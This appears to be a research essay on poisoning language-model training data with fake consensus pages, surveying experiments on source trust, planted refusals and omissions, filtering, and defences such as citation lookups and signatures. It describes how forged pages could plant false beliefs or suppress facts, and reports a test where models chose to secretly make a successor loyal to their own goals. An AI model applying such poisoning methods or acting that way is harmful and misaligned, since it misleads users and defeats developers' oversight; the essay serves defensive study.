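Developers know more about some collections than others. A developer who trusts Wikipedia can repeat its text several times in the training mix so that the model learns more from it. But this applies to the whole collection, and a reliable collection can contain bad documents. The bixonimania papers, for example, were on a genuine preprint server.

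### A professor's name as text to predict

Suppose a page states that, according to Professor Smith of Oxford, water boils at 80 degrees at sea level. The training penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so it is the same whether or not Professor Smith exists.

The name can still affect what the model learns, because the model predicts each token from the text before it. It could learn that "80" is likely after a mention of Professor Smith and unlikely in a physics textbook, and so learn what Smith supposedly said without repeating it elsewhere. But this separation is unreliable. When Slocum and colleagues labelled their synthetic documents as false, models still learned the more plausible claims as true.

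Other documents in the corpus might expose the fake professor, but the model would have to infer that Smith is fake from the absence of other mentions. A university's staff pages can teach a model who works there, but hardly any page states that someone does not. The absence of mentions is also weak evidence, because many real scientists appear on very few pages.

### How training can reward trust

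Although training does not reward a model for checking a source, it does reward it for learning which sources agree with other text. Suppose two newspapers contradict each other about the birthplaces of many people. Ten further pages give each person's birthplace, and nine of the ten match newspaper A. A model that treats the newspapers alike gives each version a probability of 0.5, so its average penalty on the further pages is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives newspaper A's version a probability of 0.9 has a lower average penalty:

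−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

Training therefore pushes the model to rely on newspaper A, even though nobody has labelled it reliable. The effect would be the same if one person had written newspaper A and all the matching pages.

The main objection to this argument is that models do learn which kinds of text are reliable. Several experiments support this, mostly on small, artificial datasets.

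### Scientific reports against novels

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the style of a text affects what a model learns from it. They invented 1,000 people and made up two conflicting sets of facts about each one, covering birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. For each person, one set appeared in five texts in one style, such as a scientific report, and the other in five texts in a different style, such as a novel. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on all of these texts.

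To see which version the model had learned better, they compared the probabilities it gave to short sentences stating each one:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)]

Here s_A and s_B are the sentences that state the facts from style A and style B, and N is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the higher probability to the style A version, so a score of 50% means no preference.

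| Comparison | Score of the first style, all facts | Birth dates only |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reports against novels | 61.8% | 75.5% |
| Scientific reports against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% |
| Newspapers against novels | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Newspapers against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Newspapers against scientific reports | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Social media against novels | 50.2% | 52.9% |
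| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |

The model favoured formal styles, but not strongly. The version from the scientific report still lost about four comparisons in ten. Birth dates also account for much of the effect, and without them the score of scientific reports against social media falls to 55.0%.

The plain wording of the test sentences does not explain the preference. When the team rewrote them in the style of a novel, scientific reports still beat novels, with a score of 64.2%. Three other models also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. Two of these were Chinese models that the team tested in Chinese. In the Pythia family of open models, the preference grew with model size.

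### Invented newspapers and the agreement hypothesis

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour certain features because text with those features agreed more often with other data during pretraining. On this view, a model favours formal text because it has learned that events reported in newspapers tend to appear in other sources, unlike events narrated in novels, and not because it prefers formality as such.

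To test this hypothesis, the researchers needed a feature the model had never seen, so they had GPT-4 invent two groups of newspaper names. For some of the fictional people, the model trained on two texts with conflicting facts, one from each group of newspapers, plus further texts that named no newspaper and supported one side or the other. For the rest, it trained only on the two conflicting texts, so any preference about them had to come from what the model had learned about the newspapers.

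When the further texts supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. As the ratio of support rose towards 9 to 1, it increasingly favoured the facts from the better-supported newspapers, even for people about whom it had no further texts. The preference grew gradually and levelled off after about ten passes through the data. The team also found the effect when all the texts named the same newspaper and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, indicated which texts were reliable.

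The same method could undo an existing preference. After training with equal support for facts in newspaper style and in novel style, the model no longer favoured newspaper style. When facts in novel style had nine times as much support, it favoured novel style.

These results show that agreement can create and reverse preferences in a finished model. They make it plausible that the preference for formal text arose in the same way, but Li and colleagues did not pretrain a model to confirm this.

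### Tags that mark reliable text

In the newspaper experiment, the model trained on everything together. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated learning about a source from learning what the source later claims. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings of letters, then trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages.

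In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about the disguised people, such as what one of them did for a living. It also trained on short statements that linked a random string to a name, such as Cleopatra. Each statement contained one of two tags, also random strings. Statements with one tag always matched the answers, and statements with the other never did.

In the second stage, the model trained only on statements about new people, some with each tag. This time all the statements were correct. The model then answered questions about these people better if the statements had carried the reliable tag.

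Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because the stage contained no questions and the model predicted statements with either tag equally well. The first stage had made the model learn more from new text with one tag than with the other. This is the best evidence for the objection, because how much the model relied on a source's new claims depended on that source's record.

The team also tested less dependable tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on whether a statement agreed with the answers. It absorbed wrong statements with the reliable tag more than correct statements with the unreliable one. A fraudulent paper in a generally sound journal might similarly do more harm than the same paper on an unknown website.

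One result suggests that a new source may not be at a disadvantage. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the disguised people's names, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, in which case it would not discount a site without a track record. But the model did better with the reliable tag when the team combined the two stages into one.

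The differences were small, and the team used only toy datasets. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. It could therefore be stronger in commercial models, but nobody has measured it in ordinary pretraining.

The effect also depended on the tag's position, and was weaker or absent when the tag came at the end of a statement. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. A model processes text from beginning to end, so a name at the bottom, where many web pages describe the author, cannot influence how it processed the claims above.

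### Site names at the head of documents

A web address could serve as such a label. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested an artificial version of this idea in *Physics of Language Models* while measuring how many facts a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens described people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest was filler about people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom never appeared.

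With the filler, models stored as little as one twentieth as much about the recurring people, relative to model size, as they had without it. The researchers then put the same special token at the start of every text about a recurring person, which reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the token, models that saw each fact 300 times learned as much as models that saw each fact 100 times without filler.

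Nobody told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and they propose adding site names to all pretraining text. They expect models to learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

But the marked text counted as useful only because its facts came up again. The biographies all described fictional people, so none was truer than the others. A propaganda site that repeats the same stories hundreds of times would also count as useful by this standard. In the experiment with tags, a statement was useful if it agreed with other text. Training can reward repetition or agreement whether or not the claims are true.

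A site name is still harder to forge than a professor's name, because a forger can name any hospital on a page but cannot publish on the hospital's domain without breaking in. Developers could use site names as part of a defence.

### How fake consensus pages imitate both signals

Reliable scientific writing tends to be formal and to agree with other text, so a model that relies on these signals will often be right. Fake consensus pages imitate both. Language models write formal, correctly spelled prose by default, and each page making the same claim adds to the apparent agreement.

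Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently, and the models in these experiments had no way to check that. In the experiment with invented newspapers, a single research team produced all the supporting texts with help from GPT-4, but the model still treated them as agreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support" from widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could easily poison a model, whether or not anyone intended it.

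However, a forger does not control the whole corpus. Where a large honest literature contradicts the fake pages, both signals favour the truth, and the model might even learn to discount the sites that host them.

The agreement hypothesis could also explain why naming experts in Slocum and colleagues' documents made so little difference. A professor's name helps predict other text only if claims attributed to professors, or to that professor, appear elsewhere.

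### Conflicting sources in a prompt

Researchers have studied the effect of sources more thoroughly in prompts than in training. Experiments with prompts show how a finished model uses text in its prompt, such as pages from a web search, but not how it would learn from the same text in pretraining.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. The models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

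Academic titles had only a weak effect. Most models slightly preferred a person with a title to one without, so adding "Professor" to a name would not help a forger much in this setting.

The team then tested whether repetition could outweigh a source's rank. They set one table from a government agency against social media posts in three arrangements and measured how much the models' preference shifted from the case with one table on each side.

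| Arrangement of the social media version | Average shift, percentage points | Version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 | Government |

A second copy from the same user added no evidence, but it swayed the models almost as much as a copy from a second user. When two users shared one table, the second user did count as another source, yet the models still sided with the government. The models evidently responded far more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

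The tables were identical, so the experiment does not show whether differently worded pages would have as much influence. Search systems can also remove identical passages before a model receives them. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider the sources cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved most of the original ranking.

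Scripted agreement between several speakers can also mislead a model when it appears in a prompt. Xu and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model discussions in which other agents chose the same wrong answer. As the number of these agents grew, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on questions where it was also reliable on the related facts, and from 76% to 60% on questions where it was unreliable on them.

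The style of a document may matter more than an author's title. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) presented false statements, such as that water is highly toxic, as tweets, blog posts, news reports or research papers. ChatGPT and two open models made the most errors when the statements appeared as research papers and the fewest when they appeared as tweets. These models are now very old, but the result resembles the preference for formal style that Li and colleagues found in training.

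Bian and colleagues also compared putting false text in the prompt with training on it, using Alpaca, one of the open models. Alpaca answered 81.1% of the questions correctly without false text, 39.4% with a single false text in the prompt, and 67.5% after all of its weights were trained on 1,846 such texts. The effects measured in prompts could therefore greatly overstate the effect of a few planted pages in training data.

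### Reliability that the prompt only asserts

If models could assess a source, an unsupported claim about its reliability should have little influence on them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how often that source was right. When the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model went from following the wrong answer 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, and a Claude model went from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little.

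Following a source described as 90% reliable can be reasonable, since the description would be good evidence if it were true. But the researchers had just typed the figure into the prompt. A web page that calls its author a leading authority makes a similarly unsupported claim.

Models can also give weight to sources described to them as worthless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered multiple-choice questions after learning which option a predictor had chosen. Both shifted towards that option even when told that the predictor was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. They did so even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled the option out. Including an answer in a prompt apparently makes models more likely to choose it, however its source is described.

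Models' ratings of real news outlets correlate with features that a forger can copy. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that models' explanations for favourable ratings often mention neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, while their descriptions of unreliable outlets often include terms such as "deep state". The keyword analysis shows only correlation, and models may also remember the reputation of well-known outlets. A new site has no reputation to remember, so a model would have to judge it by its tone and presentation.

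### Checking authority with a search tool

Unlike a model in pretraining, a chatbot with a search tool can look for a professor on the university's own website, check whether a cited article exists in the journal's archive and search for a retraction. Any of these checks would have exposed part of the bixonimania hoax. Current models can certainly carry out such searches, but it is less clear how often they do so without being asked.

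*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) is the nearest large test, though it did not use live search. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a certain news site had given a different figure and asked it to answer again. These figures ranged from a third of the true value to three times the true value. The 132 sites were real, with known popularity and with reliability scores that combined several independent ratings.

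A model that weighed its sources well would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The models tested, which included GPT-5, did this at a rate close to chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, although both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources.

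Asking a model to rate the site's reliability before it answered improved the results. This suggests that models contain some information about sources that they do not use by default. A search tool would give them more information, such as the page itself and other reports about the site, so the experiment may understate what current chatbots can do.

A rating for a whole site is also limited because the same outlet may be reliable on local politics and unreliable on medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It also cites evidence that models can adjust how much they rely on a source when the prompt includes its track record. But a missing record doesn't show that an expert is invented, since a doctoral student with a first paper has no record either.

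Evidence from real chatbots is sparse. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots that cited a Pravda site rarely warned users about it. Three chatbots did deny in 2026 that bixonimania was real, but by then a search could find reports about the hoax. A chatbot can easily find a deception that a journalist has already exposed, but it would have to do the investigation itself if nobody had noticed the deception.

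Some deceptions, such as a list of real professors who never endorsed the claim, would also pass the obvious checks. To expose the list, the chatbot would need to find the professors' actual views, and many of them may never have written about the subject. A search can also return several of the forger's own pages, which appear to confirm one another.

### What search leaves in the weights

If a model has learned a false claim in training, a good search may correct one answer, but the claim stays in the weights and can affect later answers. Many people also run open models without a search tool, and a chatbot that has one may not use it when it seems able to answer from memory.

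The chatbot would also struggle to trace such a claim to its source. Sutradhar and Roger found that models present false facts from training as their own knowledge. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a record of the source by training a simple classifier on their model's internal activity to identify which tag had introduced a fact. The classifier failed when the tag came at the start of the statement, as in their main experiment, but succeeded when the tag was in the middle, so a model may sometimes retain a trace of the source.

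This makes it hard to apply later corrections. A chatbot that searches for bixonimania can now find the retraction notice for the Cureus article. A model that trained on the article before the retraction may have kept the sentence about the disease without any record that it came from Cureus.

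## How planted pages could make a model withhold information

Planted text could also stop a model from giving true information, without teaching it anything false. Suppose a real drug occasionally damages the liver, and a user asks a chatbot about its side effects. The chatbot could fail to mention this risk in four ways, each with a different possible cause.

| Kind of withholding | The chatbot's answer | How planted text might cause it |
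|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Lists other side effects, or guesses | Honest pages about the liver damage drop out of the corpus |
| Omission | Describes the drug at length but leaves out the liver | Many added pages describe the drug without mentioning the liver |
| Refusal | States that it cannot discuss the drug | Pages claim that AI systems should not discuss it |
| Breakdown | Consists of gibberish | Pages follow the drug's name with random text |

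### Telling the four apart

An observer can usually recognise a refusal at once. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals. They distinguished error refusals, where the service returns an error message, from canned refusals, where identical text appears in reply to different questions. They classed all other refusals as "generated" and used a second language model to find them.

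Noels and colleagues assume that errors and canned messages come from separate moderation rules, and that generated refusals come from the model's training. If so, planted pages in the training data could cause generated refusals but not errors or canned messages.

A model that produces nonsense would be just as easy to notice. Graf and colleagues say an attacker might want a model to respond to chosen phrases with nonsense, which would deprive users of useful answers on those subjects. But researchers have produced this effect by planting random characters, so readable pages about a scientific consensus would not cause it.

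A single answer may not show whether a model left out a fact or never knew it. The observer can ask directly which organs the drug may harm. A model that merely left out the liver will probably name it, whereas one that doesn't know can only guess. Some models also display their reasoning before they answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model isn't ignorant of it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 topics produced an error or an empty reply, but the reasoning and the final answer often differed, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that could mobilise people.

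Noels and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing models. They expected an answer to include a point, such as the accusations of genocide against Stalin, if a large enough share of the models' answers mentioned it. This method doesn't show whether a model withheld a point or never learned it. It also misses points that most models leave out, so it wouldn't detect omissions caused by planted pages in Common Crawl if those pages affected many developers' models in the same way.

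### Gaps left by missing documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data because they wanted to release open models that lacked this knowledge. Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a specialised list. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final training stage and restored those it labelled harmless. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

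The unfiltered model correctly answered 44% of multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, and a filtered model answered 34%. Guessing would give 25%. On a general knowledge test, the unfiltered model scored 46% and the filtered one 45%. More practice with multiple-choice questions raised both models' scores on the removed subject by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap.

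The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The team then took a model trained on unfiltered text and used later training to suppress the same knowledge. The suppression soon stopped working when they trained this model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject from the same articles. Someone with access to a model's weights could use this difference to tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

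The filtered models still did well on questions about the missing facts when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. A chatbot that lacks information about the liver damage could therefore give the right answer if it searched the web and found an accurate page.

O'Brien and colleagues controlled the training data and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A forger, by contrast, can only add pages, and the genuine ones stay online. The team also tested whether adding false documents in the last stage of training would further reduce the models' knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rewrite scientific texts on the subject with false information. One version was meant to seem plausible to a layperson, and the other was close to nonsense.

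The false documents brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models familiar with the field's vocabulary, which helped them guess the answers. They also think that rewriting each text separately failed to produce a coherent set of false beliefs. False beliefs did form in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, where all the documents for a claim described the same invented world.

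This failure is weak evidence on whether planted pages can displace true knowledge, because the team added the false documents to data from which they had already removed most of the honest ones. A forger's pages would appear alongside the honest ones.

### Could spam drive out honest pages?

A forger who flooded a subject with spam might lead developers to filter that subject so strictly that they also removed reliable pages about it. This is conjecture, since none of the filtering studies measured such an effect.

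Filters aimed at a topic can discard harmless pages. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, and the documents they removed included a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. A developer who responded to vaccine spam with a list of forbidden words would probably lose pages from health authorities too, and the resulting model might know noticeably less about vaccines.

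Spam is less likely to provoke such a response. Quality filters usually score each page separately, so spam on other sites doesn't lower an honest page's score unless the developer retrains the filter or adds a new rule. A developer who notices the spam can often block the sites that host it. The Slovak content farm, for example, was on only two domains.

Spam could also crowd out honest pages if developers limit how many documents they choose per topic. Olmo 3's developers sorted their documents into topics that averaged about 400 million documents each. Adding 100,000 spam pages to an average topic would enlarge it by 0.025%, too little to displace many honest pages.

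### What a censored encyclopedia leaves out

Governments can remove honest text, and researchers studied the effect on language software before chatbots became common. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared Chinese training text from Chinese-language Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since May 2015. Baidu Baike is an encyclopedia run by a Chinese company, and every edit is reviewed before publication. Baidu Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on the protest movement, they received an error message.

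They examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Other researchers had trained one set on each encyclopedia with the same method. For a word t, such as "democracy", Yang and Roberts calculated:

s(t) = mean cos(t, positive words) − mean cos(t, negative words)

The cosine is close to 1 for words that occur in similar contexts, so a higher score means more positive associations. They averaged the scores of related words, subtracted the Wikipedia average from the Baidu Baike average and divided the difference by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

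| Subject | Stability and prosperity against chaos and decline | General words of praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and other figures the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Baidu Baike gave the Communist Party more positive associations than Wikipedia did on both word lists, and democracy more negative ones. The results for dissidents conflicted. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little about dissidents for their names to form strong associations. Two-thirds of 18 such people had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia, although Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries.

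The choice of encyclopedia also affected a program that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. The overall accuracy of the versions differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. But the versions made different mistakes. One headline reported that Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A version using Baidu Baike labelled it negative, while the matching Wikipedia version and a human labelled it positive.

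Yang and Roberts say they cannot separate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who writes for them. Word embeddings also don't answer questions, so the study shows changed associations rather than omissions. Noels and colleagues cite a newer finding that even Western language models avoided topics China prohibits when users wrote in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. The models did not avoid those topics in traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Training text is a plausible explanation, because text in the two scripts comes largely from places with different censorship.

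A forger might make a model omit a fact by adding pages that leave it out. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 pages about the drug mention liver damage, and the forger adds 1,000 pages about the drug that don't. The share that mention it falls from 80% to 40%. A model whose descriptions followed this share would mention liver damage half as often. It could still learn about the damage from the 800 pages that mention it, and report it when asked directly. The added pages need not contain any false statements, so fact-checking would not expose them. This is an inference from how pretraining works, and none of the experiments on planted text tested it.

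### Refusals in Chinese models

Training text could also make a model refuse to answer, but the evidence from China suggests that developers' choices matter more. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four models from Chinese companies refused between 10% and 60% of the time. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

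All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least, and the version tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023.

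Pan and Xu conclude that companies' compliance with government rules may be an important cause, but they don't rule out an influence from training data. Their comparison is observational, and ChatGLM, for instance, may differ from the later models in ways unrelated to the rules.

Some of the false answers are hard to classify. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model never learned who he was and made something up, or whether later training steered it away from the truth.

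### Pages about how an AI should behave

Suppose many web pages claim that scientists agree an AI should not discuss a certain drug. A model might learn this as a statement about AI systems and then follow it once post-training has taught it to act as an AI assistant. Fewer honest pages would contradict this claim than a false medical claim, because many may describe the drug's effects but few are likely to discuss whether a chatbot should talk about them.

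The closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether documents about AI change the behaviour of a model trained on them. The team pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text that a word filter had stripped of most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus machine-written documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved well in difficult situations, and the other's described systems that behaved badly. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

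The team then gave each model questions that described a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and must choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions but not those in another 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

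| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect that extended to situations they did not cover, unlike the small effect of documents about bad behaviour.

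Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with documents about good behaviour. The model with documents about bad behaviour now chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model, reversing the original effect. However, when the team added the documents about bad behaviour only late in training, an increase in harmful choices persisted.

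Documents about good behaviour were almost as effective when added late in training as when spread throughout it. The team gave one model such documents only in the last 1% of its training before post-training. After post-training, it chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many tokens of these documents, spread throughout. A forger can't choose when a model trains on a planted page, but some developers repeat pages with high quality scores late in training.

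Pages written to discourage an AI from discussing a subject would probably present silence as the responsible choice, which would make them resemble the documents about good behaviour that had the stronger effect. But those documents described AI systems making decisions, whereas fake consensus pages would mostly report what experts recommend. However, Hu and colleagues found that documents stating a rule in ordinary prose could change an agent's behaviour after post-training, though only in response to a trigger.

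The dose was also very high. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be about 71 million average web pages. Each covered situation had only about 2,800 documents of each kind, which sounds more achievable, but the results don't show what 2,800 documents about a single subject would do alone. The documents about good behaviour all encouraged similar conduct, and their effect on situations they didn't cover shows that they reinforced one another.

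Tice and colleagues measured which of two written actions a model chose, not whether it declined to answer a user's question. None of these studies trained a model on fake expert pages about a subject and then counted its refusals.

### Whether post-training would override the pages

The main objection is that developers use post-training to teach models when to refuse, so pages from pretraining should matter little. Tice and colleagues' post-training included about 150,000 example conversations on safety and 26,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A developer who wants a chatbot to discuss medicines can add examples of it doing so.

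Other experiments support this objection. The jailbreak that Zhang and colleagues planted did not persist through post-training, and neither did most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

The persistence Tice and colleagues found is weaker counter-evidence than it first appears. Their safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while their test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so post-training did little to oppose what the models had learned about those situations. Safety examples like these teach refusals most directly, so post-training would probably do more to counteract a planted refusal. The team also trained only one model per condition and did not use the more elaborate post-training methods common at leading companies.

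Post-training can't include an example for every subject, so when a user asks about an obscure drug, the model has to generalise from requests it learned to answer or refuse. What it learned about the drug in pretraining could affect whether it treats the question like the ones it answers or the ones it refuses. Fake pages that described a harmless subject as dangerous might therefore lead to refusals even if they never mentioned AI.

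O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents, whereas general tendencies, such as whether a model tries to comply with harmful requests, do not depend on precise knowledge. In their tests of two small models, removing toxic and harmful text from the training data made the model only slightly harder to retrain to comply with such requests. A model's general tendency to refuse may be similarly hard to change with a few thousand pages, but those pages might still change what it believes about one subject, and so whether it treats questions about that subject as dangerous.

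Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text includes such pages, then giving both the same post-training. They would ask each model ordinary questions about the targeted subject and about a similar subject that the pages did not mention. If the model trained on the planted pages refused more often than the other, but only on the targeted subject, the pages would be the likely cause.

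## Ways to verify sources before and during training

A chatbot could have detected the bixonimania hoax by searching for the lead author's university. Developers could run the same kind of check on web pages before training, change how a model learns from the pages, or try to repair the model afterwards.

### Where a page came from

Developers already use blocklists, and they could extend them with ratings of each site's reliability. Looking up a site takes almost no computation, and blocking it removes all of its pages at once. The Pravda network is easy to block this way because researchers already track its domains. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for harmful material before training. It considers smaller developers and makers of open models most at risk because they rely more on public data and filter it less.

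A forger's new site won't be on any list of rated sites. The August 2026 archive has 40.2 million hosts, so ratings for 10,000 sites would cover 0.025% of them. Excluding all unrated sites would remove most of the web from the corpus, but keeping them would leave the forger's site in. A site with a good rating can also host unreliable pages, as the bixonimania preprints showed.

Graf and colleagues propose treating visitors' comments separately from the rest of a page, though they did not measure the effect. The extraction software could delete comments or filter them more strictly. The developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Deleting comments would also remove honest text, such as a reader's correction below a programming tutorial. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs 85.2% of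 the pages with comments that the team found, so changing its default settings could have a large effect. These measures would not stop fake consensus pages on a forger's own sites, where the forger writes the main text.

The team also suggests comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating pages with new comments as riskier. A developer could apply the same idea to whole sites and distrust new ones, but about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 archive were new, and most of them presumably belong to honest sites. Holding new sites back for some months would give journalists time to expose a fraud, but it would also make the corpus less current. Even a year's delay would not have caught bixonimania, which Nature reported on two years after the first preprint.

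### What a signature proves

A digital signature is much stronger evidence of who published a text than a name on a page. The publisher creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one secret, and makes the other public. Its software reduces the text to a short code and uses the private key to compute a signature from that code. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

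A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text. If a hospital publishes its public key on its own website, a statement signed with the matching private key almost certainly came from the hospital, unless somebody stole the key. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true or that the signer knows anything about medicine. Signatures from different keys also don't show that different people signed, because one forger could create a thousand keys and sign a thousand pages with them.

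Signatures therefore protect against impersonation, and only if enough honest publishers use them. Suppose 1% of honest pages carry a recognised institution's signature and no fake pages do. A fake page is then only 1.01 times (1/0.99) as likely as an honest one to be unsigned, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a page is fake. If 90% of honest pages carried signatures, a fake page would be 10 times as likely to be unsigned. The developer would also have to check signatures before extracting the text, because extraction alters the page.

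### Looking up authors and citations

Programs can search public records of scientific publications and researchers. Crossref, a non-profit, registers DOIs, which are permanent codes for publications, along with each work's title, authors and journal. It also distributes a database of retracted papers. ORCID, another non-profit, gives researchers ID numbers that distinguish them from others with the same name. Crossref's records are free to download, so a developer could check millions of citations on its own computers.

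Suppose a page claims that kidney specialists agree that a certain mineral water prevents kidney stones. It cites a 2022 trial by Dr Helen Marwick of the University of Eastmoor in a real kidney journal and gives a DOI. The doctor, the university and the trial are all invented. A program could check the page as follows:

1. It looks up the DOI in Crossref and finds no record, or finds a paper with a different title.
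2. It searches the journal's records for the title, in case somebody mistyped the DOI, and finds nothing.
3. It searches ORCID for a Helen Marwick who lists the trial and finds nobody.
4. It looks for the university in a register of research institutions and finds no such place.

Each failure could have an innocent cause. Many older papers and small journals have no DOIs, and many researchers have never registered with ORCID. But the four failures together are a good reason to exclude the page or have a person review it. The same procedure would have raised doubts about the second bixonimania paper, which cites three journal articles that do not exist.

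The procedure would have worked less well on pages that cited the hoax. The preprints were real documents, and the Cureus article carried no retraction notice until March 2026, so a developer who finished a corpus in 2025 would have found nothing wrong with citations to either. An ORCID record is also weak evidence that an author is genuine, because anyone can register and add works to their own record.

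Suppose the forger rewrites the page about mineral water to cite a genuine paper by a real professor of nephrology. The page also quotes her as saying that specialists agree about the water, which she never said. Crossref has the paper, ORCID lists it under her name, nobody has retracted it, and she has a staff page at her university. The page passes every check because these records are genuine, but none of the records shows whether she said the quoted words.

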